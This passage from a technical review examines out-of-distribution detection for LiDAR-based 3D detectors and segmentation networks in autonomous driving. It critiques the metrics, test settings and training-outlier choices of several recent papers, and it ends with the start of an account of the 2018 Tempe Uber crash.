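Suppose a batch contains 49 known objects, each with a p of 0.9, and one unknown object with a p of 0.1. With the ordinary loss, the known objects contribute 5.2 in total and the unknown one 2.3. With a focal loss and the common setting γ = 2, the known objects contribute 0.05 in total and the unknown one 1.9, so training concentrates on the unknown object.

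The pooling step replaces each feature with its largest value in a 3 × 3 block of cells. Soum-Fontez and colleagues say this gathers information within a radius of 2.1 m. That could help when the predicted centre of a bus is slightly wrong, but it may also mix a stroller's features with those of the person pushing it.

The table shows the results of these changes, in per cent. All versions learn from true labels.

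| Version | AUROC | FPR-95 | AUPR-E | AUPR-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 85.2 | 52.6 | 17.6 | 70.4 |
| 512 features only | 77.3 | 66.9 | 10.2 | 79.1 |
| Interpolation only | 85.4 | 51.6 | 17.8 | 70.6 |
| Focal loss only | 86.8 | 50.6 | 15.7 | 99.7 |
| Pooling only | 88.7 | 44.5 | 26.5 | 71.8 |
| 512 features and interpolation (MMOOD3D) | 88.6 | 43.2 | 27.1 | 70.5 |
| All four (HD-OOD3D) | 88.6 | 51.1 | 20.0 | 99.7 |

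In the table, MMOOD3D has two of the four supposed differences, the 512 features and the interpolation. Kösel and colleagues also describe bilinear interpolation in their 2024 paper. Only the focal loss and the pooling are new.

Interpolation raises AUROC by only 0.2 points on its own, but by 11.3 points when the network uses 512 features. Soum-Fontez and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance differences in training may account for part of this difference.

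The paper gives HD-OOD3D's AUROC as 88.6% here and in the study of test settings, but as 86.8% in the comparisons with other methods and other training outliers. The other three metrics are identical in all four places, so one AUROC value is probably a typo with swapped digits. With either value, MMOOD3D is at least as good on AUROC and clearly better on FPR-95 and AUPR-E.

### An AUPR-S that does not fit the other results

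The case for HD-OOD3D therefore depends on its AUPR-S, which is 99.7%, compared with 70.5% for MMOOD3D. The base detector is frozen, so its boxes and classes are the same in both cases, but Soum-Fontez and colleagues take an AUPR-S below 99% to mean that the detector has become worse on known classes.

An AUPR-S of 70.5% is also hard to reconcile with a test in which unknown objects are rare. Suppose there are u unknown hits for each known hit. AUPR-S is lowest if every unknown object scores as more normal than every known one. When the list reaches a share r of the known objects, precision is then r/(r + u), and the area under the curve is

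∫₀¹ r/(r + u) dr = 1 − u · ln((1 + u)/u)

For u = 0.02, roughly the ratio of the labels, this gives 0.92. Even the worst possible ranking would have an AUPR-S of 92%.

The final test uses only scans with at least one unknown object, so u is higher there. Even the worst possible ranking would reach an AUPR-S of 70.5% with one unknown hit for every seven known ones. MMOOD3D's ranking is much better than that, with an AUROC of 88.6%, so the same AUPR-S would require more unknown than known hits. Random guessing would then give an AUPR-E above 50%, but the table lists 27.1%.

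Another result points to a calculation error. CenterPoint's own confidence and MaxLogit have the same AUROC, FPR-95 and AUPR-E, as expected from two scores that rank detections in the same order. Their AUPR-S should also match, but the paper reports 99.4% and 98.6%. In the nuScenes comparison by Kösel and colleagues, the rescaling classifier had an AUPR-S of 99.73% on one version of CenterPoint and 99.48% on the other.

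Tied scores are one possible cause. If 29% of known objects share the same most-normal score, the first point on the curve lies at a recall of 29%, and a calculation that leaves out everything before that point would return about 71%. The focal loss tends to produce less extreme scores and so fewer ties, which would explain why the versions in the table above that use it avoid the problem.

Whatever the cause, the AUPR-S values are not a good reason to prefer HD-OOD3D to the earlier classifier.

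### Stricter test settings make the same method look better

To select the detections used to evaluate OOD scores, Soum-Fontez and colleagues first discard boxes below a confidence cut-off. They then match each remaining box, from the most to the least confident, to the nearest unmatched label within a maximum distance. As on nuScenes, they exclude boxes and labels left unmatched from the evaluation.

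The table shows how these two settings affect HD-OOD3D. The last column is calculated from the published figures by multiplying the hits on unknown objects by the share of those hits flagged when the threshold accepts 95% of known objects. The published figures are all percentages except for the cut-off and the distance.

| Cut-off | Distance | Hits, known | Hits, unknown | AUROC | FPR-95 | AUPR-E | All labelled unknown objects flagged |
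|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 m | 49.3 | 22.8 | 91.0 | 43.7 | 22.2 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 39.0 | 7.6 | 93.6 | 32.6 | 24.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 m | 50.6 | 26.2 | 88.6 | 51.1 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 m | 42.4 | 11.7 | 91.4 | 38.7 | 22.1 | 7.2 |

At a distance of 0.5 m, raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.5 improves all three OOD metrics. But of every 1,000 labelled unknown objects, the detector reports 76 instead of 228, and the OOD method flags 51 instead of 128. The higher cut-off gives the vehicle fewer false classifications, but it also leaves the vehicle with no box for many strollers and motorcyclists that the detector would otherwise have detected but misclassified.

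The metrics probably improve because a higher cut-off removes difficult cases among both known and unknown objects. It removes about a fifth of the hits on known objects, likely including many of the distant or half-hidden ones that determine FPR-95. The unknown objects that remain tend to be close and have enough points to distinguish them from the known classes.

The matching distance has a similar effect. At a cut-off of 0.5, increasing the distance from 0.5 m to 2 m raises the number of unknown hits by half but lowers AUROC from 93.6% to 91.4%. CenterPoint has learned the dimensions of known classes, so its boxes may fit unknown objects badly. If it places a 12 m box at the front of an 18 m articulated bus, the centres of the box and the bus are 3 m apart, so they would not match even at 2 m.

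A longer matching distance also allows wrong matches. If the detector reports a person twice, the test could match the extra box to the stroller in front of them. The test would then count an OOD method as wrong for correctly treating the person as known. Soum-Fontez and colleagues expect a longer distance to improve AUPR-E, but in their results at a cut-off of 0.5, AUPR-E falls from 24.8% to 22.1%.

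HD-OOD3D's AUROC ranged from 84.9% to 93.6% across all the settings tested. It was lowest in the setting with the most hits on unknown objects (38.9%). By the calculation above, that setting also let HD-OOD3D flag the largest share of all labelled unknown objects, 14.5%. A developer who chose the settings by AUROC would therefore get a detector that misses more unknown objects.

The choice of scans affects AUPR-E in particular, which rises from 12.6% to 20.0% when the test uses only scans that contain an unknown object. The other scans lower the score because they add known objects that the method can wrongly flag, but no unknown objects. The lower figure is closer to performance in real driving, since most streets contain none of the rare classes most of the time.

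Soum-Fontez and colleagues found that the order of matching affects AUROC, which was two points higher when they sorted boxes by the detector's confidence instead of the OOD score. Another advantage of sorting by confidence is that each OOD method receives the same matches.

They recommend that future studies state these settings and report how many objects the base detector finds. Without this information, readers cannot compare AUROC values from different papers. Rankings within one paper are more reliable when all methods share the same detections, though they still cover only the objects the detector found. Hit rates also need careful reporting, since one table in the paper gives 24.1% for unknown objects and another gives 26.2% for the same final settings.

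### Detectors for objects of any class

No OOD score can recover an object that the detector has not put a box around, so other research tries to detect all objects, whatever their class. In *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a detector, OP3Det, to decide only whether a region contains a separate physical object. They judge it mainly by average recall, the share of labelled objects that a predicted box overlaps sufficiently. Extra boxes don't lower average recall, which makes sense when many real objects in a scene have no label.

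The main obstacle is that 3D datasets label few classes. OP3Det therefore finds additional training objects in camera images with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines regions around chosen points. When run on a 64 by 64 grid of points, SAM also outlines fragments of objects, such as a chair leg.

To reduce the fragments, OP3Det drops the less promising of any points that lie too close together in 3D. It does this with four different minimum distances and combines the results. A separate image detector then removes outlines that don't cover a whole object. Finally, OP3Det turns each remaining image box into a 3D box by clustering the 3D points inside it.

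On SUN RGB-D, a dataset of indoor scenes, using SAM's raw outlines lowered recall for new classes from 54.2% to 50.0%. The cleaned outlines raised it to 69.2%. Adding image features to the detector, with a learned weighting between image and 3D features, raised it further to 78.8%. The best ordinary detector in the comparison reached 65.3%.

The evidence for street scenes is much weaker. Liu and colleagues trained OP3Det on KITTI with labels for cars only and tested it on cars, pedestrians and cyclists together. Its average precision was 66.75, compared with 65.74 for the best existing detector. KITTI contains far more cars than pedestrians or cyclists, so this figure is a poor measure of how well OP3Det finds the classes it was not trained on.

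OP3Det also needs camera images while the vehicle is driving, so it is not LiDAR-only. It does not separate known from unknown objects, so it would still need a classifier or an OOD score. If it found more of the distant and half-hidden unknown objects, the OOD score's AUROC could fall even though the vehicle missed fewer objects.

### Five substitutes for real unknown objects

To compare training examples, Soum-Fontez and colleagues train the same small network on unknown objects from different sources, then test it on the real unknown classes in Argoverse 2.

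**Gaussian noise** changes a known object's features instead of its points. The method adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature and labels the result unknown. Real unknown objects are unlikely to differ from known ones independently in hundreds of features. If the feature map ends in a ReLU, as is common, its values are never negative, so the network could recognize the artificial examples by their negative values alone.

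**ModelNet insertion** adds 15 to 25 3D models to each scan, including chairs, lamps, vases and wardrobes. Soum-Fontez and colleagues sample 200 points on each model's surface, thin them out, assign intensities typical of Argoverse 2 and enlarge the object by a factor of up to four. They do not describe removing the scan points behind it. The models also include cones, which the network learns to flag as unknown even though construction cones are a known class.

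**PointMixup** blends two objects by pairing their points and moving each point part of the way towards its partner:

new point = (1 − λ) · x + λ · y

If point x is 1.6 m high on a pedestrian, point y is 2.8 m high on a truck and λ is 0.5, the new point is 2.2 m high. Soum-Fontez and colleagues choose λ between 0.3 and 0.7. A blend of a pedestrian and a truck looks unlike either, but a blend of two similar cars is still a car, so the network learns to flag some ordinary cars as out-of-distribution unless the pairing avoids such cases.

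**Resizing** follows the recipe of Kösel and colleagues, which stretches or shrinks known objects separately in each direction.

In each training scan, **top-5 labelling** takes CenterPoint's five most confident detections that do not overlap a labelled known object and labels them as unknown. These can include real strollers and dogs, but also background that the detector has mistaken for an object.

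The table's results are in per cent. The last two rows come from Soum-Fontez and colleagues' comparison of complete methods, and the methods in those rows use no training outliers.

| Source of unknown examples | AUROC | FPR-95 | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on features | 66.5 | 84.5 | 3.7 |
| ModelNet insertion | 70.6 | 78.7 | 5.0 |
| PointMixup | 72.1 | 72.4 | 7.4 |
| Resizing | 77.2 | 75.3 | 6.3 |
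| Top-5 labelling | 81.9 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
| True labels | 86.8 | 51.1 | 20.0 |
| None: CenterPoint's own confidence | 76.6 | 86.5 | 4.3 |
| None: ODIN | 85.9 | 61.6 | 9.8 |

On all three metrics, ODIN, which adds no trained network to the detector, beats the networks trained with any of the five substitutes for true labels. Soum-Fontez and colleagues conclude that methods with an added network are superior, but on this test that holds only for networks trained on true labels.

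ODIN may have done well because of the choice of unknown classes. ODIN gives a low score when several classes have similar logits, and an object such as a motorcyclist may resemble both a bicyclist and a pedestrian. Soum-Fontez and colleagues did not include the maximum softmax score, which ranked slightly above ODIN on nuScenes.

On Argoverse 2, resizing barely improves on the detector's own AUROC, although it had the lowest FPR-95 on the voxel version of CenterPoint in the nuScenes test. Kösel and colleagues attribute part of the nuScenes result to the many small unknown objects in that dataset. Resizing shrinks objects more often than it enlarges them, so its examples resemble bins and debris more than school buses.

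### Whether automatic labels need the right objects in the training data

Top-5 labelling outperformed resizing, but automatic labelling assumes that the training scans contain unknown objects and that the detector can localize them, as Kösel and colleagues object. Soum-Fontez and colleagues deliberately kept scans with unknown objects for this method, so the network may have seen strollers and school buses labelled "unknown" during training.

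However, most of the automatic labels probably do not mark objects from the unknown classes. The validation scans contain an average of 1.2 unknown objects each, and the detector finds about a quarter of them at the final settings. If the training scans are similar, only about 0.3 of the five labels per scan would mark such an object. The other 4.7 would be false detections or objects outside both class lists. Much of the network's success might therefore come from learning what CenterPoint's mistakes look like in general.

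Soum-Fontez and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 labels per scan and report that five worked best. Choosing the number requires a test with labelled unknown objects, so the method still partly depends on the labels it is meant to replace.

For a company with a large fleet, the assumption is reasonable for objects such as strollers, which probably appear many times in its recordings even if nobody has labelled them. The assumption is much less reasonable for objects the fleet has never encountered. Researchers could measure the difference by removing all scans with dogs and school buses from training, then testing the method on those two classes separately from the others.

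### VOS and LS-VOS

Adding random noise to features is the crudest way to create unknown examples without changing a scan. VOS, an image-based method, instead fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class, samples from it, and keeps the samples that are unlikely for that class. An additional detector output then learns to separate these samples from the features of real known objects.

Piroli and colleagues adapted this to LiDAR in LS-VOS, but without assuming that the features follow a Gaussian. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a feature vector into a shorter code and then reconstructs the original from it. To create an outlier, they add noise to the code of a known object and reconstruct a feature vector from the result. The noise added to each of the code's 128 numbers is

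noise = β · (α + a random number between 0 and 1)

With the usual settings, α = 0.25 and β = 1, a code value of 2 becomes a value between 2.25 and 3.25. A larger β moves the outliers farther from known objects. A small α can produce outliers that are almost identical to known objects, which makes the two hard to separate during training.

The noise is never negative, so it moves every outlier in the same general direction from its starting point. Unknown objects that differ in the opposite direction would have no examples near them unless the decoder happens to produce some.

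Piroli and colleagues tested several kinds of artificial outlier on KITTI with the PV-RCNN++ detector. They used "outlier" to mean a false or badly placed detection. Calibration error measures the gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training outliers | AUROC (%) | FPR-95 (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (detector's own confidence) | 94.04 | 32.34 | 0.28 |
| Known features with added noise | 93.79 | 33.23 | 0.26 |
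| Pure random noise | 94.78 | 29.00 | 0.31 |
| Blends of correct and false detections | 95.08 | 27.91 | 0.32 |
| VOS | 95.07 | 28.35 | 0.31 |
| LS-VOS | 95.50 | 26.47 | 0.35 |

Adding noise to known features performed worst, as in the Argoverse 2 test, but the choice of outliers matters much less here, with a spread of 1.7 AUROC points compared with 15.4 for the five substitutes on Argoverse 2. LS-VOS also trains on real false detections, which are what it must find in the test. Piroli and colleagues do not report a result for training on false detections alone, so it is unclear how much the artificial outliers add.

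LS-VOS continues to train the detector together with the new output, so it is not a post-hoc method. Average precision rose from 55.8 to 59.8 for pedestrians but fell slightly for cars and cyclists. Calibration worsened, and the retrained detectors tended to report more objects per scan. Piroli and colleagues warn that this may require a stricter threshold, which in extreme cases would reject real road users. LS-VOS barely changed detection accuracy on the much larger Waymo dataset.

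### Inserted models and resized objects in LiON

The poor result for ModelNet insertion could be due to how Soum-Fontez and colleagues inserted the models. In *LiON*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic procedure for a network that scores every point instead of every box. They criticize resizing because it produces unnatural point densities that a network can exploit.

LiON takes its objects from ShapeNet, a collection of 220,000 models in 3,135 categories, and tries to insert an average of six per scan. It moves each model to a random place, rotates it, enlarges it by a factor of up to seven and sets it on the ground. It then finds existing scan points that lie in nearly the same direction from the sensor as a point on the model, and changes their distance to match the model's. The number of points in the scan stays the same, so inserted objects have a realistic density and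 cast a shadow.

Xu and colleagues combined these ShapeNet objects with resized ones and tested the network on SemanticKITTI, where the unknown class was "other vehicle". AUPR, calculated here like AUPR-E, was 43.7% with both types of training object. Removing the ShapeNet objects lowered AUPR by 1.9 points and raised AUROC by half a point. Removing the resized objects lowered AUPR by 14.6 points and AUROC by about three points.

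Resizing was therefore far more useful than realistic insertion, despite the unnatural point densities. This agrees with the AUROC results on Argoverse 2, but the test class may favour resizing, since a stretched car probably looks more like an unfamiliar vehicle than a chair does. Xu and colleagues defend the ShapeNet models with an evaluation in which the network gradually rejects more points. Segmentation errors among the remaining points fell steadily with ShapeNet training, but fell and then rose again with resizing. They suggest that resizing represents unknown objects that are very different from known ones, but not similar ones.

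*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* creates artificial anomalies by displacing existing points in the scan, a step called Point Raise. It uses no external models or resized objects. The network scores each point by the difference in energy between its logits for known and unknown classes, rather than by the energy of the known classes alone.

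## Tests on unusual objects recorded with LiDAR on the road

A chair recorded on the road hides the ground behind it and reflects the laser according to its own materials, so it lacks the clues that an OOD method might use to recognize a pasted object. The STU and DriveOSS datasets contain such objects. Their creators did not use a detector to select the objects, whereas Huang and colleagues kept only inserted objects that PointPillars had detected. STU and DriveOSS are for segmentation networks, not box detectors.

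### How the objects got onto the road

In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) presented what they believe is the first public LiDAR dataset for finding anomalies on roads. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), they placed some objects, such as a computer monitor, in a controlled environment and drove past them slowly. They came across others, such as a bucket, while driving on public roads.

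*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) also includes both deliberately placed objects and objects encountered by chance. The anomalies include cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders, backpacks, shopping carts and fallen signs. The table combines figures from *DriveOSS* with the hardware list in the supplement to *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*.

| | STU | DriveOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Ouster OS1-128, 128 beams | Ouster OS1-128, 128 beams |
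| Scans | 9,982 | 12,661 |
| Sequences for testing anomalies | 19 validation, 51 test | 17 validation, 16 test |
| Conditions | Clear, daytime | Clear, cloudy, night, rain, snow |
| Labels in these sequences | Known, anomaly or unlabelled, with a separate number for each anomaly | 19 known classes, anomaly or ignored |

Both datasets are short. At ten scans per second, STU covers about 17 minutes of driving if its scans are consecutive, and the DriveOSS test set covers about six. The same object, such as a chair, can appear in dozens of scans, so the datasets contain far fewer distinct objects than labels. Mosco and colleagues count 1,965 anomalies in part of STU, but this figure probably includes many repeated views of the same objects.

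Staging also limits which objects can be recorded, because researchers can safely put a chair or a surfboard on a road but not a deer or a wheelchair user. None of the six anomaly groups in DriveOSS contains animals or people, so the dataset mainly tests detection of debris and abandoned objects. Anomalies are also much more common in these recordings than in ordinary driving.

DriveOSS counts an unfamiliar object as an anomaly only if it is on the drivable surface or right next to it. Its evaluation ignores benches, bus shelters and bins farther away. STU similarly leaves rubbish bins, lamps and parking meters unlabelled. A bike rack on the pavement, like the one PointPillars reported as a pedestrian, would probably also be ignored, so these datasets can't be used to test whether a method would catch that error.

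### Scoring points instead of boxes

Unlike box-level tests, point-level tests also count objects that the network overlooks. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an ordinary network labelling an armchair as part of the road, which counts as an error on STU.

The 19 known classes in DriveOSS include road, buildings, fences and vegetation, so a method must recognize all of these as normal. A box-level method, by contrast, has to handle a tree only if the detector draws a box around it.

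In a point-level test, a chair at 10 m counts about 25 times as much as the same chair at 50 m. A method that flags only the near chair finds half the objects but about 96% of the anomalous points.

Average precision (AP) again works like AUPR-E, but FPR-95 is defined the opposite way from the box-level studies. Here the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous points, and FPR-95 is the share of known points wrongly flagged, so an FPR-95 of 3% on STU is not comparable with 37% on nuScenes.

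Even an FPR-95 of about 3% can produce many false alarms when anomalies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 labelled points in a scan are anomalous, a method with an FPR-95 of 3.3% flags about 3,300 known points along with 95 anomalous ones.

STU also evaluates whole objects. The methods group flagged points into clusters, and a cluster counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled anomaly by more than 50%, as a share of the points in either. Object recall is the share of anomalies found in this way. Recognition quality also penalizes false objects:

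recognition quality = correct / (correct + ½ · false + ½ · missed)

With 100 anomalies, 25 correct clusters and 40 false ones, recognition quality is 25 / (25 + 20 + 37.5), or about 30%. Panoptic quality is this value multiplied by the average overlap of the correct clusters.

### Relative Energy Learning

Methods without extra training did badly on STU. For example, MaxLogit reached an AP of only 0.95% on the test set. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* therefore trains the network on artificial anomalies made from the road surface.

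The Point Raise step picks a random road point and collects all points within a radius of 0.25 to 0.75 m. It pulls this patch together towards the scanner, then lifts each point by a random height between 0.25 and 0.75 m. To pull the patch together, it multiplies the horizontal coordinates of a point at distance d by

s = e^(−a(d − d_min)), where a = ln(d_max / d_min) / (γ(d_max − d_min))

Here d_min and d_max are the distances of the nearest and farthest points in the patch. With γ = 1, the farthest point moves to the same distance as the nearest. With γ = 2, the setting that worked best, a patch that extends from 10 m to 11 m shrinks to between 10 m and about 10.5 m, forming a compact clump above the road.

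The network has two logits per known class, an ordinary one and a "negative" one for anomalies. The score compares the two groups:

ΔE = ln(Σ e^(negative logits) / Σ e^(ordinary logits))

Suppose two classes have ordinary logits of 3 and 0 and negative logits of −1 and −2. ΔE is ln(0.50 / 21.1), or −3.7, which indicates a known point. Adding 10 to all four logits would change the ordinary energy score but not ΔE.

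The artificial examples affected AP more than the formula for the training loss did. AP on the validation set was 10.7% with Point Raise, but only 1.5% when the network trained instead on unlabelled points, such as those on bins and lamps. Three other energy-based training losses, combined with Point Raise, reached between 5.3% and 9.8%.

### Neural Distribution Prior

Five of the six people who wrote Neural Distribution Prior had also worked on Relative Energy Learning. The newer method addresses class imbalance. In one fully labelled STU sequence, vegetation, road and pavement account for most of the more than 90 million points, while rare classes such as people, traffic signs and bicycles make up less than 0.5%. A network trained on few bicycles may classify them with low confidence, and a fixed threshold could then flag them as anomalies along with the debris.

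The method multiplies each point's OOD score by a learned weight of at least 1. To compute the weight, it converts the point's logits into 16 numbers and compares them with a learned table with a row of 16 numbers for each class. It then averages the rows, giving more influence to those most relevant to the point, and a final layer turns the result into the weight. If a point on a bicycle and a point on a fallen branch both have a score of 0.5, a weight of 1 would leave the bicycle point at 0.5, and a weight of 3 would raise the branch point to 1.5.

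In the best version, the score before weighting is the extended energy:

extended energy = ln(1 + e^ΔE)

This increases with ΔE, so for the same logits it ranks points in the same order as relative energy. Any improvement must therefore come from the weights or differences in training.

Li and colleagues make the artificial anomalies differently. Their Perlin Raise step applies Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, to a road patch with a radius of 0.75 to 1.5 m. It lifts the 30% of points with the highest noise values by up to 0.4 m, according to those values, and labels the largest connected group as an anomaly. These bumps lack the shadows that real objects cast, but training on them still helps the network find real objects.

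The table shows AP on the STU validation set for different versions of the method.

| Version | AP (%) |
|---|---|
| Training on unlabelled points only | 2.1 |
| Unlabelled points and raised patches, treated alike | 11.0 |
| Full method without the learned weight | 58.7 |
| Raised patches only, with the learned weight | 67.1 |
| Full method | 74.2 |

The learned weight adds at most 15.6 points to AP. Without it, AP is still more than five times the 10.7% of Relative Energy Learning, which used the same type of network and the same pretraining data. The shape of the raised patches may explain much of this difference. The training loss also gives artificial anomalies 10,000 times the weight of known points, compared with 100 times in the earlier method. No experiment separates the effects of these two changes.

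The full method also trains on unlabelled points. Many of these belong to ordinary street furniture, so their target anomaly probability is 0.9 instead of 1. This soft target is probably not essential, since a target of 1 gave nearly the same AP, 73.1%. The loss for these points is also milder, growing linearly instead of logarithmically, which may matter more.

It is also unclear whether the learned weights correct for class imbalance. A fixed correction based on class frequencies lowered AP from 56.9% with the ordinary energy score to 23.9%, while the learned weights raised it to 66.5%. The gain could come from the extra trainable layers instead. Li and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates for each class, which would directly test the class-imbalance explanation.

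The method barely changed overall segmentation quality on STU, from 52.7 to 52.4, but quality for the road class fell from 71.5 to 40.4, while quality for terrain rose from 30.8 to 65.1. Training on altered road patches may have affected how the network recognizes roads, although road quality did not drop similarly on SemanticKITTI.

### Checking the tenfold improvement

Li and colleagues report an AP of 61.31% on the STU test set and call it more than ten times the previous best. The STU team verified the results on the hidden test labels. The table compares these results with earlier ones and with LIDO, the prototype-based method of Mosco and colleagues. The number of false objects is calculated from the published recall and recognition quality.

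| Method | AUROC (%) | FPR-95 (%) | AP (%) | Object recall (%) | False objects per 100 anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 84.5 | 81.5 | 0.95 | 26.1 | about 2,300 |
| Deep ensemble | 86.7 | 58.1 | 5.17 | 16.8 | about 200 |
| Relative Energy Learning | 96.3 | 21.7 | 10.17 | 34.0 | about 450 |
| LIDO | 93.7 | 34.3 | 14.99 | – | – |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 99.3 | 3.3 | 61.31 | 25.6 | about 38 |

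The claim holds against the deep ensemble, the strongest earlier method in Li and colleagues' table. However, their own Relative Energy Learning had already reached 10.17%. They cite that paper but leave its result out of the comparison. Their new method improves on Relative Energy Learning about sixfold and on LIDO about fourfold. They may not have known LIDO's result, because they presented their method at the same 2026 conference.

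The fourfold improvement is still large, but it comes from reporting far fewer false objects. The method finds only about a quarter of the test anomalies, slightly fewer than MaxLogit and clearly fewer than Relative Energy Learning. A lower threshold might find more anomalies but also produce more false alarms.

Object recall for Li and colleagues' method also roughly halved between the validation and test sets, from 50.5% to 25.6%. Relative Energy Learning fell from 49.3% to 34.0%, while MaxLogit and the ensemble changed by about one point or less, so the test set is much harder for only some methods. Li and colleagues compared settings such as the size of the learned table on the validation set, so their method may be overfitted to the anomalies in that set.

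### Results on DriveOSS

The best AP on the DriveOSS test set is 12.6%. Yan and colleagues did not test Relative Energy Learning or Neural Distribution Prior, and none of the methods they tested trains on artificial anomalies. The low scores therefore do not contradict the STU results. The table shows some of the LiDAR-only combinations of a segmentation network and an OOD score that they tested.

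| Network and score | AUROC (%) | FPR-95 (%) | AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former, maximum softmax | 26.4 | 99.5 | 0.27 |
| P3Former, RbA | 89.8 | 45.9 | 3.53 |
| Mask4Former3D, maximum softmax | 79.4 | 98.7 | 10.27 |
| Mask4Former3D, RbA | 67.9 | 100.0 | 12.57 |
| LIDO | 91.7 | 32.7 | 4.44 |

The same score can work well with one network and badly with another. With P3Former, the softmax AUROC was far below 50%, so softmax confidence was usually higher for anomalous points than for known ones. Adding camera images to Mask4Former3D lowered AUROC and AP for all five scores that Yan and colleagues tried.

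Mask4Former3D with RbA has the highest AP, even though its FPR-95 is 100%. This can happen when a score ranks only a few anomalous points above the known points. For example, if an eighth of the anomalous points rank above all known points and the rest rank at the bottom, AP is about 12.5% and FPR-95 is close to 100%.

LIDO has the most usable ranking at high recall, but it still produces too many false alarms. Yan and colleagues chose a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous points in the validation scenes and applied it to the test scenes. LIDO's average intersection over union (IoU) on the known classes then fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, because it labeled many points from known classes as anomalous. Its IoU on the anomalies was only 1.1%.

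These results also provide little evidence about bad weather. DriveOSS includes rain and snow, but 77% of the anomalous points in the test set come from clear scenes, so the combined scores mostly reflect clear weather.

### How much the scanner explains

Ordinary objects can look unfamiliar in scans from a new sensor. Mosco and colleagues trained LIDO only on 64-beam scans, then tested it on STU, and they describe a severe domain gap between the two. An ordinary segmentation network had an average class overlap of 65.0% on their modified SemanticKITTI scans but only 36.8% on STU. Errors on known objects can easily become false alarms, so the change of scanner probably lowers the OOD scores on STU.

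But training on scans from the same scanner model as the test set does not guarantee a higher AP. Relative Energy Learning and Neural Distribution Prior both start from a network trained on SemanticKITTI and Panoptic-CUDAL. Yan and colleagues note that Panoptic-CUDAL uses the OS1-128, the same scanner model as STU and DriveOSS. Relative Energy Learning still had a lower AP on the STU test set than LIDO, which was not trained on any 128-beam scans.

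For the DriveOSS test, Yan and colleagues trained LIDO on data that included OS1-128 scans. LIDO had an AUROC of 91.7% and an FPR-95 of 32.7% on DriveOSS, compared with 93.7% and 34.3% on STU. These results do not suggest a large benefit from matching the training and test scanners, but the comparison is not controlled because the scenes and objects also differ.

LIDO's AP was also low when the training and test scans came from the same scanner, ranging from 4.0% to 10.6% for single inserted objects across the three datasets that Mosco and colleagues built. The scanner is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for low AP. The much larger difference between Relative Energy Learning and Neural Distribution Prior, which share their pretraining data, suggests that the main reason is the training method. Training LIDO with and without Panoptic-CUDAL and testing both versions on STU would measure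 the scanner's effect more directly.

### What carries over to box detectors

Researchers have tried some of these ideas in box detectors. LIDO groups the features of known objects around prototypes, as MLUC does, and treats short feature vectors as possible signs of an unknown object, as ALOOD does. The energy score performed poorly there, ranking last among the simple scores on nuScenes. Neither Kösel and colleagues nor Soum-Fontez and colleagues tested negative logits or raised road patches.

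Raised patches would be easy to add to the training data of a classifier like the one Kösel and colleagues trained on resized objects. During training, the classifier could use the feature vector at the patch's position, even if the detector predicted no box there. On the road, though, it could only score debris that the detector had put a box around.

A second obstacle is that box-level studies usually leave the base detector unchanged. Relative Energy Learning's AP on STU fell from 10.7% to 4.0% when only its added layers were trained. A post-hoc version for boxes might lose a similar share of the benefit.

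The type of unknown object matters too. On Argoverse 2, ODIN beat networks trained on any of five substitutes for real unknown objects, but on STU, training on raised patches worked far better than methods without artificial anomalies. Raised patches resemble debris on a road but not a motorcyclist or a school bus, so training on them is more likely to help a box detector with debris than with unfamiliar road users.

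Testing this would require recorded hazards with 3D boxes, and the existing options are limited. nuScenes has 3D boxes for debris, but debris makes up a small share of its unknown objects. Mosco and colleagues report that CODA, a collection of unusual objects from existing driving datasets, contains 1,500 scans and 5,937 objects with bounding boxes. They do not say whether the boxes are 2D or 3D, but Yan and colleagues list CODA among the image benchmarks. Mosco and colleagues also warn that some of CODA's unusual objects may appear in training data. The 2025 review by Li, Kang and colleagues lists KITTI, SemanticKITTI and nuScenes as LiDAR driving datasets for evaluating OOD methods, but it lists no dataset recorded specifically for road hazards.

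STU could be a starting point because it labels each anomaly separately. Researchers could draw a 3D box around each object's visible points, run CenterPoint on the scans, and count how many anomalies it detects before comparing OOD scores. They would first need to train CenterPoint on box-labeled scans from a similar scanner. Otherwise, it could miss a chair simply because the scans are unfamiliar.

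A vehicle could also run a point-level method alongside its box detector. If many points inside a "pedestrian" box looked anomalous, the vehicle could treat the label with caution. It could also treat a cluster of anomalous points as an obstacle even if the detector had drawn no box around it. LIDO took 68 milliseconds per scan on a desktop graphics card in the DriveOSS tests, and PointPillars takes about 16. Running one after the other could therefore fit within the 100 milliseconds between scans, but it might not on a vehicle's slower computer.

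## What crash investigations and recalls show about unusual objects

Datasets such as STU test whether a method flags an unusual object, but not what the vehicle does next. Official crash and recall records sometimes cover both. One of the most detailed records comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### The Tempe crash

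At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The SUV carried a roof-mounted LiDAR with a range of over 100 m, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was normally to follow its lane. The system assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its previous positions.

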